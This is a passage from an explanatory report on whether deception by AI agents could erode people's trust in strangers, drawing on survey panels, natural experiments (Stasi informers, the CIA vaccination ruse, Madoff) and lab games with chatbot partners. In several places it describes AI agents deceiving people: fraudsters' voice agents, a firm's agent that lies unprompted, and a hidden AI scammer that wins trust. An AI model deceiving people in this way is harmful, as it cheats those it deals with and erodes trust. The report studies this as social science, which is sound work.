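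The quarter of people who switched answers may not all have changed their minds, because two interviews can't separate lasting change from passing moods. If nobody's view had really changed, but each person gave an untypical answer 15% of the time, perhaps because of a bad day or a different idea of who "most people" are, about 25% would still have switched between the two interviews. In that case, though, as many people would have lost trust as gained it, so the three-point difference suggests either a small real rise or an unusually low starting point. The first interviews began about a week after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic.

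Generative AI came into wide use during those five years, and more of these people gained trust than lost it. This is only weak evidence against a large early effect on adults, because many other things changed over the same period and the second interviews took place before Pew's unusually low reading of November 2025.

Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that each year, people turning 18 replace the 1.5% of adults who die. If the newcomers are 17 points less trusting than the people they replace, average trust falls by about a quarter of a point a year, or 12 points over 46 years. That equals the whole fall in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018.

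The gap between generations is about that large. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 44% of Americans aged 65 and over said that most people can be trusted, compared with 26% of those under 30. Silver and colleagues show that Americans born more recently are less trusting than earlier generations were at the same age, so the gap is not only an effect of aging and can lower average trust over time.

If trust forms mostly in youth, AI agents could do their most lasting damage to people who are now children. Cheated adults might recover their earlier trust within two years, but these children would have no higher level to return to. The damage would take decades to appear in national polls. If growing up among deceptive agents made each new generation 10 points less trusting than it would otherwise have been, then after ten years these people would be 15% of adults, and average trust would be 1.5 points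 lower. After 30 years the gap would be 4.5 points and still growing.

How likely this is depends again on how trust forms. If children learn trust mainly from their parents, as Uslaner argues, agents would affect them mostly through what parents teach, such as never to believe a voice on the phone. If people learn trust from their own dealings, the agents' behaviour would affect them directly, but the damage would be easier to reverse, because young people who later met honest agents and strangers would become more trusting.

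There is little evidence on this age group. *Trust in Time*, a doctoral dissertation from Lund University, points out that most research on how trust forms relies on adults, and it uses a Swiss panel that includes people from the age of 14. *Better understanding the development and social determinants of generalized trust* also notes that few studies follow trust as people grow up, and describes an 11-year study of young people in Switzerland that examined the influence of family relationships and mistreatment by peers. Neither study shows what happens when some of the strangers a child meets are machines. In the Marquette poll, trust among the youngest American adults rose between 2021 and 2026, so any such effect is either small or still to come, but the people growing up with AI agents are not yet adults.

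### People who were never cheated

Panel studies of victims compare people who were cheated with people who weren't. This is a serious limitation here, because people would also hear about deception by AI agents in the news and in conversation. If hearing about it made victims and non-victims equally less trusting, the panel would show no effect of fraud even though trust had fallen in both groups. In the model that Janssen and colleagues used, any change shared by both groups is counted as an effect of the passage of time. The test by Kiley and Vaisey has the same limitation, since the constant *α* absorbs any shift of everyone's answers in the same direction.

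Scams do some harm to people who weren't cheated themselves. In the Gallup survey, 65% of adults who lived with a scam victim said the scam had harmed their own well-being, compared with 73% across all affected households, including the victims. We don't know whether the scam also changed what they thought of strangers. Victim studies also treat the many people who spot a scam and hang up as unaffected, even though they know someone tried to cheat them.

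Shocks that reach everyone can lower trust quickly, and even Uslaner accepts that major collective events can change how much adults trust others. The Swiss Household Panel, which measures trust every year, added an extra survey in May and June 2020. Average trust on a scale from 0 to 10 had dropped from 6.3 to 5.8, and 15% of people's trust scores had fallen by at least one standard deviation. In the next regular survey, which began that autumn, the average was back at 6.3. The question's alternative to trust was "you can't be too careful", which in a pandemic could also refer to infection, so part of the drop may not have been about honesty. The recovery also came as the first emergency eased, whereas deception by AI agents might continue for years.

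Sceptics can reply that online fraud has already been such a shock, and that trust still rose in several rich countries while fraud spread. Besides the World Values Survey figures, Silver and colleagues cite the European Social Survey, which measures trust on a scale from 0 to 10 and also shows it rising in many European populations. These national figures capture any effect on people who only heard about fraud, which the victim panels miss. If fraud greatly reduced trust, something else must have raised it by even more in each of these countries.

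This is good evidence against a collapse in trust, but a larger rise could have hidden a loss of a point or two. To measure a loss that small, researchers need to compare people exposed to a deception, or to news of it, with otherwise similar people who were not.

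## Natural experiments: secret informers, a fake vaccination campaign and an investment fraud

Researchers can make comparisons like this when a deception comes to light and some people are much closer to it than otherwise similar people. Economists have studied three such natural experiments in detail: the East German secret police's network of informers, a vaccination campaign that the CIA used as cover in Pakistan, and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. In each case, researchers found that people came to distrust others who had done nothing wrong. Only the East German research measured trust in strangers. The other two studies tracked behavior, counting vaccinated children and the money investors left with their advisers.

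### Informers in East Germany

In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, close to 1% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People generally knew there were informers around them, but not who they were.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, examined whether people who had lived among more informers were less trusting after Germany reunified in 1990. They used a panel survey that first interviewed East Germans in June 1990, so they knew where each respondent had lived under the old regime and could follow those who moved away. They measured the share of each county's population who actively spied for the Stasi, excluding people who only helped with logistics. This share averaged 0.38% and ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%,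 with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, or 14 informers per 10,000 people.

A simple comparison of counties would be misleading because the Stasi didn't recruit at random. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where trust and civic life were already stronger.

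They therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's central government held all legislative power, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory. These neighbouring counties had the same laws and similar economies, but could have quite different numbers of informers.

Even adjoining counties can differ for local reasons. A history of conflict in one of them, for example, might have both attracted informers and lowered trust. Lichter and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts the number of informers but should affect trust only through that number. For each county, they used the average share of informers in the other counties in its district. If a county has far more informers than its neighbour across the district border, and the other counties in its district also have many, the likely reason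 is a zealous district office rather than something about the county's own residents. The method uses only the part of the difference that the district averages predict.

On this comparison, one standard deviation more informers lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 standard deviations. The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, so the difference was still present 13 to 18 years after the Stasi was dissolved. With the same increase in informers, people in work earned 84 euros less a month, and the share of time people spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher. These economic gaps appeared only in the mid-1990s, whereas interest in politics was lower from the start. That order is consistent with lost trust reducing income, although the Stasi also damaged some people's careers directly.

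The harm probably came from living among unknown informers rather than from learning their names later. Turnout was already lower in heavily watched counties at the 1990 elections, two years before East Germans gained the right to read their Stasi files. The survey didn't measure trust that early, so it is less certain when trust fell. The effects were weaker among people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

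Every county had informers, so estimating the whole network's effect requires extrapolation. Lichter and colleagues put the difference between the existing coverage and none at 2.84 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 0.098, the fall in trust for each standard deviation of coverage, gives a total fall of about 0.28 standard deviations, almost the same as the fall after repeated violence in the German panel of crime victims.

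The comparison would fail if the paired counties had already differed in trust before the Stasi existed. Lichter and colleagues checked this with records from the 1920s and 1930s on turnout, unemployment, religion and other characteristics, and found no significant differences. But with only 102 county observations and standard errors mostly around 0.2 standard deviations, they could have missed an earlier difference as large as the effect on trust.

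*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) also compared neighbouring counties across district borders and used the same survey, but found no effect on trust in strangers, household income or education. The table gives the change in trust for a one-standard-deviation increase in informers, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

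| Comparison | Change in trust in strangers | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lichter and colleagues, all counties | +0.07 | 0.00 to +0.13 |
| Lichter and colleagues, neighbouring counties | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.05 |
| Lichter and colleagues, neighbouring counties with the instrument | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 |
| D'Acunto and colleagues, neighbouring counties | 0.00 | −0.09 to +0.09 |

The lack of an instrument in D'Acunto and colleagues' study can't explain the disagreement, since Lichter and colleagues found nearly the same fall with or without one. The samples differed more, as D'Acunto and colleagues studied only heads of households and included the original respondents' children, among whom Lichter and colleagues also found weaker effects. If both teams' figures are in standard deviations, a fall of 0.03 to 0.09 would be compatible with both. The Stasi probably reduced trust in strangers,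 but the figure of 0.1 is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. The disagreement over income also matters, because it affects any estimate of the cost of lost trust that relies on the 84 euros.

### Fear or deception

East Germans had two reasons to be guarded. The person they were talking to might be deceiving them, and the state might punish them for what they said. A student could lose a university place, or a worker a promotion, because of an informer's report, and relatives of the regime's critics regularly got into trouble too. By the threshold in the worked example, if one acquaintance in a hundred is an informer, speaking freely stops being worthwhile once the possible loss is about 100 times the gain. Losing a career could easily be that bad, so someone could keep quiet while believing that 99% of people were honest.

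Lichter and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding political arrests to their analysis. Arrest rates were barely related to the number of informers, and controlling for them hardly changed the results. This is evidence against fear of prison as the explanation, but arrest records don't cover penalties such as a refused promotion. The regime also lost its power to punish in 1990, so people who still distrusted strangers in 2008 were not responding to a current threat, though they may have kept habits they formed under the regime.

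The results of D'Acunto and colleagues point more towards fear. Decades after reunification, people from heavily watched counties went to church less often, although they were no less religious, and were less likely to place themselves at either political extreme. D'Acunto and colleagues interpret this as lasting conformity to the norms of the old regime. If they are right, people under surveillance learned to avoid standing out but did not come to think less of others. Lichter and colleagues, however, found weak signs of slightly more support for the far left and far right in these counties. Because the two teams used the same survey and disagree about the direction of the effect, it is hard to put much weight on either of these political findings.

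A fraudster's voice agent can take someone's money, but it can't have them expelled from university, as an East German informer could. To the extent that fear caused the East German losses, they overstate the effect of deception alone.

### A vaccination campaign as cover

Early in 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To confirm this, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for getting DNA from the children there. The health workers he hired did not know the campaign's purpose, and the vaccines were apparently safe. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

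The Pakistani Taliban, who had long campaigned against vaccines, now accused health workers of spying for the CIA and claimed that polio vaccination was a conspiracy to sterilise Muslims. The ruse supported only the first claim, and only weakly. Afridi's team was tiny compared with Pakistan's roughly 110,000 female community health workers, so the chance that any particular vaccinator was a spy remained close to zero.

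*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the damage by comparing children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. It measured support by an Islamist coalition's vote share in the 2008 election. Most parents who accept the polio vaccine do so in the first three months of a child's life, so the parents of a baby born in January 2011 had usually decided before the news broke, while the parents of a baby born that August decided after it. The study compared the change between older and younger children in districts with strong Islamist support with the same change in other districts. This comparison cancels out anything that altered vaccination equally across the country, such as economic growth.

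Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. Pakistan as a whole did not see a fall of that size. In a summary of their work, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann show that rates stayed stable where Islamist support was low. The percentages are relative to average rates of 28% to 45%, depending on the vaccine, so the gap was about 10 or 11 percentage points. The averages are low partly because the researchers counted only vaccinations that interviewers could see on a child's card.

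A draft by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) has a lower figure for the same effect in its abstract, 12% to 20%. That figure is for districts one standard deviation apart in Islamist support. The published figure is about twice as large because it is for districts at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are nearly two standard deviations apart.

Distrust also spread from vaccinators to other health workers. In areas with more Islamist support, parents became less likely to consult doctors and other formal health workers about a sick child, and more likely to consult spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists. For each standard deviation of support, the share of mothers who gave birth with a traditional attendant rose by 3.8 percentage points. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of support, nearly the average district's yearly total of 0.9, although this comparison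 rests on only four years of data.

The evidence counts against the alternative explanation that vaccinators stopped visiting these districts. Official records analysed in the draft show that the number and size of vaccination drives did not change differently where Islamists were stronger. The Taliban began killing health workers only in July 2012, when the last children in the main sample were being born. Vaccination also fell more among girls than boys, by about three points for polio. Vaccinators had no obvious reason to skip girls, but parents who believed the sterilisation rumour, which focused on girls, had a reason to refuse.

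The gap between boys and girls also suggests that propaganda caused much of the fall in vaccination, since the ruse itself had nothing to do with fertility. Mainstream Pakistani media covered the ruse widely, yet vaccination fell most where many people did not use or trust those media. It also fell more where many people got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban. The survey behind these last two comparisons dates from 2013, so the events may have influenced people's answers. Intimidation seems to have mattered less than belief, because the number of violent incidents involving the Taliban explained little once Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann accounted for Islamist support. But they could not observe the ruse and the propaganda separately, so it remains unclear how news of the ruse alone would have affected vaccination.

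The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012. Around then, vaccinators began carrying religious rulings and videos in favour of vaccines, and campaigns enlisted local clerics. These efforts may have reduced the effect, or it may have faded because the news was by then a year old. Nobody has separated the two explanations.

### Madoff's victims and their neighbours

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones, until it collapsed in December 2008. Estimates of the losses depend on how one treats fictitious profits, and later estimates range from $10 billion to $17 billion. Many victims were Jewish people and charities, who often trusted Madoff because he belonged to the same community.

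Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, examined what happened to investment advisers who had no part in Madoff's fraud. They located the victims using a court list of more than 10,000 names and studied 3,951 advisory firms from 2006 to 2010, excluding firms that had allegedly invested with Madoff. They counted a firm as more exposed if it had clients in states with more victims per head. Two firms with offices in the same county could differ in exposure if, for example, only one had clients in Florida.

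After the fraud came to light, a firm with exposure one standard deviation higher managed 4.9% less money than it otherwise would have. Its chance of going out of business in the next two years was 1.2 percentage points higher, an increase of 44% on an average of 2.7%. Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew $363 billion because of the fraud. Direct victims' losses can explain less than 5% of that, so most of the money must have belonged to people Madoff had never cheated.

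About $97 billion went into bank deposits, which the US federal government insures up to a limit. Investors moved from trust to assurance. They still dealt with strangers, and even with financial firms, but chose ones whose honesty mattered less to them.

The distrust spread mainly between people who knew each other. Bank deposits grew over 5% more than they otherwise would have in postal areas where a victim lived, and almost 3% more where the nearest victim lived elsewhere but within ten miles. Beyond ten miles there was no detectable effect. Withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. Madoff was national news, so the effect should have reached much further if media reports had been the main cause. These comparisons can't show whether everyone in the country also became a little more wary.

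Investors only partly distinguished between advisers. Firms that ran private funds, as Madoff's did, lost more than ordinary wealth managers. Firms that also offered financial planning, which involves more personal contact, avoided about three-quarters of the loss. But firms with custody of their clients' money did not lose significantly more than firms without it, so investors seem to have overlooked the feature that matters most for theft. They judged advisers by their resemblance to Madoff's firm and by personal familiarity, neither of which would have protected them from Madoff, whose victims had often felt they knew him.

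The main doubt is whether the 2008 financial crisis, during which the fraud collapsed, caused the withdrawals. Madoff's victims were older and richer than average, and their neighbours might have moved money to banks anyway. Gurun and colleagues found similar withdrawals when they compared areas with the same age, income, wealth and Jewish share of the population. Areas with many victims had not withdrawn unusual amounts in earlier years, including after the technology bubble burst. The crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the $363 billion total is much less certain than the existence of an effect, because it applies one estimate to the entire industry.

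The money had not returned by 2012. One possible explanation is persistent distrust, which fits the feedback trap because people who leave an honest adviser stop seeing evidence of his honesty. Another is inertia, since people often leave savings where they are. Without a survey of the investors, we can't tell how much each contributed.

### What made the damage spread and last

The three cases share some features that could explain why distrust spread to innocent people. The table shows which are present in each case and which are likely to apply to AI agents.

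| | Stasi informers | Vaccination ruse | Madoff fraud | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceivers were close to the people they deceived | Yes | No | Often | Sometimes, as with companion apps |
| Punishment or threats | From the state | Some, from the Taliban | No | Rarely |
| Someone gained by spreading distrust | The Stasi | The Taliban | Nobody obvious | Possibly |
| People could not tell innocent from guilty | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Often |
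| How long the damage lasted | Into the 2000s, but disputed | Weaker after about a year | At least four years | Unknown |

The only feature all three cases share is that people had no reliable way to tell the innocent from the guilty. An East German could not know which colleague was reporting on her, and a Pakistani parent could not know whether a vaccinator was a spy. The damage was smaller where honest people could set themselves apart. Financial planners kept most of their clients, and vaccination partly recovered when clerics began to vouch for it. Neither result is conclusive. The planners' clients, for example, may have been calmer to begin with.

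AI agents often meet this condition, since a voice on the phone gives few clues about whether it belongs to a person, an honest firm's agent or a fraudster's agent. Thousands of firms may also use the same underlying model. If one firm's agent is found to lie without being told to, customers have some reason to suspect the other firms' agents, even if every firm is honest. Unlike the suspicion of Pakistani vaccinators, this suspicion would be partly justified, but it would be suspicion of agents, not people.

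Damage to trust may last longer when the betrayal happens within a close relationship. The Stasi and Madoff both exploited personal ties, and the effects persisted for years. Fraud victims in China, who may often have been deceived by strangers, recovered within about two years. But distrust can also spread without close ties, as it did in Pakistan. Most AI agents deal with people briefly, as callers, sellers or customer service. The main exceptions are companion apps and agents that fraudsters use to build a friendship or romance over weeks. An agent that imitates a relative's voice also exploits a close tie, but the victim soon learns that the relative did not betray her.

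State punishment was central only in East Germany, so distrust can spread without it, although it may explain why the East German effect lasted longest. State punishment would also be a factor with AI agents if a government used them as informers. Lichter and colleagues think that electronic surveillance would harm trust between people less than human informers do, because it doesn't turn friends and colleagues into spies, but that it could still damage trust in institutions.

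A small deception can do great harm when people who benefit from distrust exploit it. In Pakistan, one doctor's fake vaccination campaign contributed to a large fall in vaccination, but only where an organised group had an audience for its claims. The Stasi spread distorted stories about its targets to isolate them. An ordinary fraudster, by contrast, needs people to keep trusting strangers. Publicising what AI agents do could benefit politicians who want to dismiss genuine recordings, governments that want to divide a rival country, and companies that sell protection against fraud. Such publicity could also be accurate and useful, but it would do harm if, like the sterilisation rumour, it led people to avoid something much safer than they believed.

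In both Pakistan and the Madoff case, people seem to have learned distrust from those they already trusted, such as neighbours and clerics. If the same holds for AI agents, a relative's story about a fraudulent call will change more minds than a national news report, and the loss of trust will be concentrated in particular communities, where a national poll could easily miss it.

Three cases can't show how often exposed deception has such effects. Researchers chose them because the deceptions were dramatic and the damage seemed likely to be measurable, and there is no similar set of studies of exposed deceptions that changed nothing. The deceivers were also all human. An East German who learned that a colleague had informed on her had some reason to think less of people, but someone who knows she was deceived by an AI agent has less reason to.

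## Controlled experiments: how people treat strangers who may be AI

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely tell whether someone knew they were dealing with an AI. In an experiment, they can control who plays against an AI, how it behaves and what the players know about it. Most of these experiments have used honest or even generous AI, so they mainly show how people respond to AI partners in general. Very few come close to testing whether dealing with a dishonest AI changes how much people later trust other humans.

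### Partners who are AI and partners who might be

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people in the UK play five short online games for money. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of human players, who kept whatever it earned them. In the open version, participants gave one answer in case their partner made the decision and another in case ChatGPT made it. In the hidden version, the partner could hand the decision to ChatGPT without the participant knowing, and the participant gave a single answer.

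In the trust game, the sender chooses whether to send 2 of her 5 units. If she does, the 2 units become 6, and the receiver can return any part of the 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, two players earn more if they name the same planet. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and if the other refuses, both get nothing.

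| Decision | When a human decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides for the partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Units returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Name the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Units offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

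These gaps range from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, and the largest is in the decision to trust. ChatGPT's play mostly doesn't explain them. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and it made higher offers than people did in the ultimatum game. Players who didn't cooperate in the stag hunt earned 5 units when they could have earned 8. But ChatGPT returned little in the trust game, so senders who distrusted it were right. The senders couldn't have known this, because players didn't learn any results between games. People who had used ChatGPT before were just as wary of it.

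Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes a similar penalty in an earlier study, from 2019, in which people played 50 rounds of a cooperation game. A bot won more cooperation than real people did when it posed as a person, but less when players knew it was a bot. This happened even though the bot's strategy was better for both sides, and telling players that they would do better to treat it like a human made no difference. But in the group games of *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who thought one teammate was an AI rated trust and fairness about the same as people who thought all their teammates were human.

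In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, the penalty disappeared when players didn't know who was deciding. These players handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT and expected others to do so too, yet in every game they treated an unknown partner much as they would treat a human.

The results from Dvorak and colleagues count against pooling, in which people treat every partner as an average one. Their index combines the games to measure how far a player's choices raised earnings. When players knew whether their partner had delegated the decision to ChatGPT, the index averaged 0.71 towards humans and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. When this was hidden, ChatGPT made 41% of decisions, so pooling would have produced an index of about 0.68. The actual index was 0.71, the same as towards known humans. Players seem to have given strangers the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because of the social norm against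 insulting people that Dunning and colleagues proposed.

People may be less forgiving when they have more to lose. Senders in this trust game risked only 2 units, whereas the deceiver in the worked example takes 20 times what an honest stranger brings. The AI also had not cheated anyone beforehand. The penalty for known AI may be somewhat exaggerated, because players in the open version answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

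An AI that hides what it is can win more trust than a person, as one did in the scam experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025).

### Learning from partners of unknown kind

Players who see the results of many games can learn whom to trust, but only if they can connect good and bad results with the right kind of partner. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied this with 675 people in small groups, most of which mixed humans and bots. In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and met two candidates. She could ask both a question and read their replies before giving her points to one candidate or keeping them. If she gave the points away, they tripled, and the chosen candidate returned any number from 0 to 30. Pairings changed every round, so selectors could learn about types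 of candidate but little about individuals.

The bots ran on the language model GPT-4o, with no instructions on strategy. They returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the humans in the same groups. Their replies were about two and a half times as long. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. But selectors who didn't know bots were in the game picked humans slightly more often than bots. These selectors made the best available choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in all-human groups.

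Selectors also misjudged both types, expecting far too little from bots (13.7 points) and somewhat too much from humans (12.8). Their error about humans grew over time. In the first round, they expected 11.8 points from humans, who offered 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7, but humans offered only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors attributed the bots' generosity to humans.

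A longer paper by the same team, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), models how this happens. In the model, a selector moves her expectation part of the way towards what she received after each result. Suppose she expects 12 points from humans and gets 19 from a bot she takes for a human. If she moves a fifth of the way, she will expect 13.4 from the next human. The model matched selectors' beliefs when it allowed results from one type of candidate to change expectations of the other. Disappointing results from humans also made selectors expect less of bots.

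It is less clear that the bots improved selectors' opinions of people. Selectors expected humans to return 12.8 points on average in both the all-human and the mixed groups. Their error was larger in the mixed groups only because the humans there returned about a point less, a difference that could be due to chance. The bots' generosity may have kept selectors from noticing that the humans around them were becoming less generous. Selectors in all-human groups did notice when candidates broke their promises, and adjusted their expectations.

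If hidden agents cheated, the same confusion should make people think worse of humans than they deserve, but neither paper tested this. In the all-human groups, candidates returned an average of 12.3 points for the 10 that a selector gave up. This suggests that if some candidates were agents that returned nothing, and selectors couldn't recognise them, investing in a random candidate would lose points on average once these agents made up 19% of candidates.

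Labels helped selectors a great deal. In the second study, some groups saw icons showing which candidates were bots. Selectors in these groups were biased against bots at first, giving humans 59% of their early investments, but that share fell to 42% in the last five rounds. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. Unlike the players in the 2019 study, they learned to trust an openly artificial partner, possibly because they could compare bots and humans directly. But labels corrected their view of bots much more than their view of humans, whom they continued to overestimate.

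The longer paper adds a third study, with 18 rounds instead of 10. In groups without labels, selectors became more likely to keep their points, especially those whose expectations were least accurate. This is some evidence that people withdraw when they can't tell humans from AI, even if the hidden AI is generous. But the withdrawal was small, and selectors still invested in about 91% of rounds in the second half of the game.

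### Writing that may come from an AI

In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. Participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as participants who believed that humans had. But participants who believed the set was mixed distrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or sounded artificial to them, which Jakesch and colleagues called the replicant effect. Humans had written all the profiles, so these participants distrusted hosts who had not used AI.

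The replicant effect differs from pooling because readers trusted only the writers they suspected less, rather than everyone. This protects most honest people but hurts those who happen to write like a machine. Dvorak and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their players saw no text from their partners and so had no basis for suspicion. Separate raters in that study mostly couldn't identify ChatGPT's decisions from the choices alone. When they also saw a short written justification, they did better than chance in four of the five games.

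Other experiments have looked at people who disclose that they used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. People consistently put less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. The resulting paper, *The transparency dilemma*, covers tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. Trust was lower whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

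Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. Because disclosure still lowers trust, people have a reason to hide their use of AI if they think they won't be caught. If exposure loses them twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, hiding it loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players delegated slightly more often in secret (41% of decisions) than openly (38%). Laws that require disclosure therefore reduce trust in the people who obey them, though the University of Arizona notes that this effect may fade as AI use becomes normal.

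Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), trace the penalty to three impressions that have little to do with fraud. People see someone who used AI as departing from normal practice, less committed to the work and less authentic. In their example, a human resources manager tells colleagues that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. She has deceived nobody, but her colleagues may still feel that she avoided using her own judgement. AI can thus lower trust in a person who relies on it, but this is distrust of one person for something she did and isn't evidence about trust in strangers generally.

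Readers often prefer AI-assisted writing when they don't know AI was involved. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI help, and had more than 11,000 others rate the paragraphs blind. In the main study, AI help made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and their paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Writers also seemed friendlier and better educated. In a further test with 8,798 readers, the more the AI distorted the impression a writer made, the more readers trusted the writer.

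AI help also makes writing less useful for telling strangers apart. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Cover letters on Freelancer.com lost their value in a similar way. Most writers weren't trying to mislead anyone. They preferred the AI's paragraph 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time, even though many said they disliked some of the distortions, such as making their politics seem more extreme. Warnings about these distortions didn't change what they did. Readers who later found out about the AI help might still feel deceived, and the experiments on exposure suggest that they would trust the writers less than if the writers had admitted it.

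### Does distrust reach people who deceived nobody?

In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, the quiz on AI images slightly lowered trust in news, although readers then used the newspaper more. It also raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, about six times as much as it lowered trust. When Campante and colleagues asked about each outlet separately, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by less than 1% of its average score, compared with about 6% for the tabloid *Bild* and 13% for the social network X. These readers already had a low opinion of X, so a small drop looks large in percentage terms, but the quiz clearly didn't lower trust in every source equally.

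The extra visits came mainly from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and were clearest in the first five days. Readers didn't say they would pay more for news. The AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes another experiment with the newspaper, which ran from 12 September to 1 October 2025 with a planned sample of about 100,000 subscribers. A sample that large should give a more precise estimate of how such information affects reading and subscriptions.

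Good behaviour may not be enough to restore trust in someone who has lied. In a 2006 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, participants repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner who behaved badly at first and well afterwards. If the partner had only been selfish, trust recovered once he behaved well for long enough. If he had also lied about what he would do, trust did not fully recover within the experiment's few rounds, even when he apologised and promised to change. This suggests that a deceptive agent would do more lasting harm to its own reputation than a merely selfish one. Because the researchers measured trust only in that partner, the result doesn't show whether deception would also reduce trust in other people.

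Experiments that mislead their participants provide some evidence on whether being deceived makes people more suspicious later. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* cites findings that people who have been through such an experiment are more suspicious of experimenters and less willing to take part again. Experimenters are a narrow group, and the effect would matter much more if people also became suspicious of strangers who had nothing to do with research.

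Distrust seems to spread easily from one AI to another. In an experiment described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who watched a single AI do something harmful became more distrustful of AI systems in general. This effect was larger than the increase in distrust of other humans among participants who watched a human do harm. If the same holds for deception, a deceptive agent that people know to be an AI would mostly damage trust in other AIs, not in people.

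The closest thing to a direct test of whether people's experience with AI carries over to how they treat humans had less comforting results. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. A program actually controlled all of these partners, so the supposed bots and supposed humans behaved identically. Some always cooperated, some always defected, some chose at random, and some copied the participant's last move (tit for tat). Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner who really was human.

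People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the new partner. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of people who thought they had played a human. For example, if 60% of those who thought they had played a human cooperated, about 42% of those who thought they had played a bot would. The earlier partner's behaviour also affected cooperation. Participants whose earlier partner had always defected at first treated the new person normally, but from the third round they cooperated less than those whose earlier partner had chosen at random. Participants whose earlier partner had played tit for tat cooperated more. Harrell and Traeger found no significant difference between bots and supposed humans in how strongly the partner's behaviour carried over.

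So people can become less cooperative with a human after a partner they knew was a machine acted selfishly, even though the human had no part in it. This isn't necessarily a loss of generalized trust. The new game began straight after the old one and had the same rules, so participants may have carried over a habit of play rather than an opinion about people. In the first experiment, both people in each new pair came from the same condition, so two people who had just faced a defecting bot could have provoked each other. The second experiment avoided this by pairing people regardless of their earlier partner, and the carry-over still appeared. The bots also only refused to cooperate and didn't make promises and break them, so nobody was deceived about what a partner would do.

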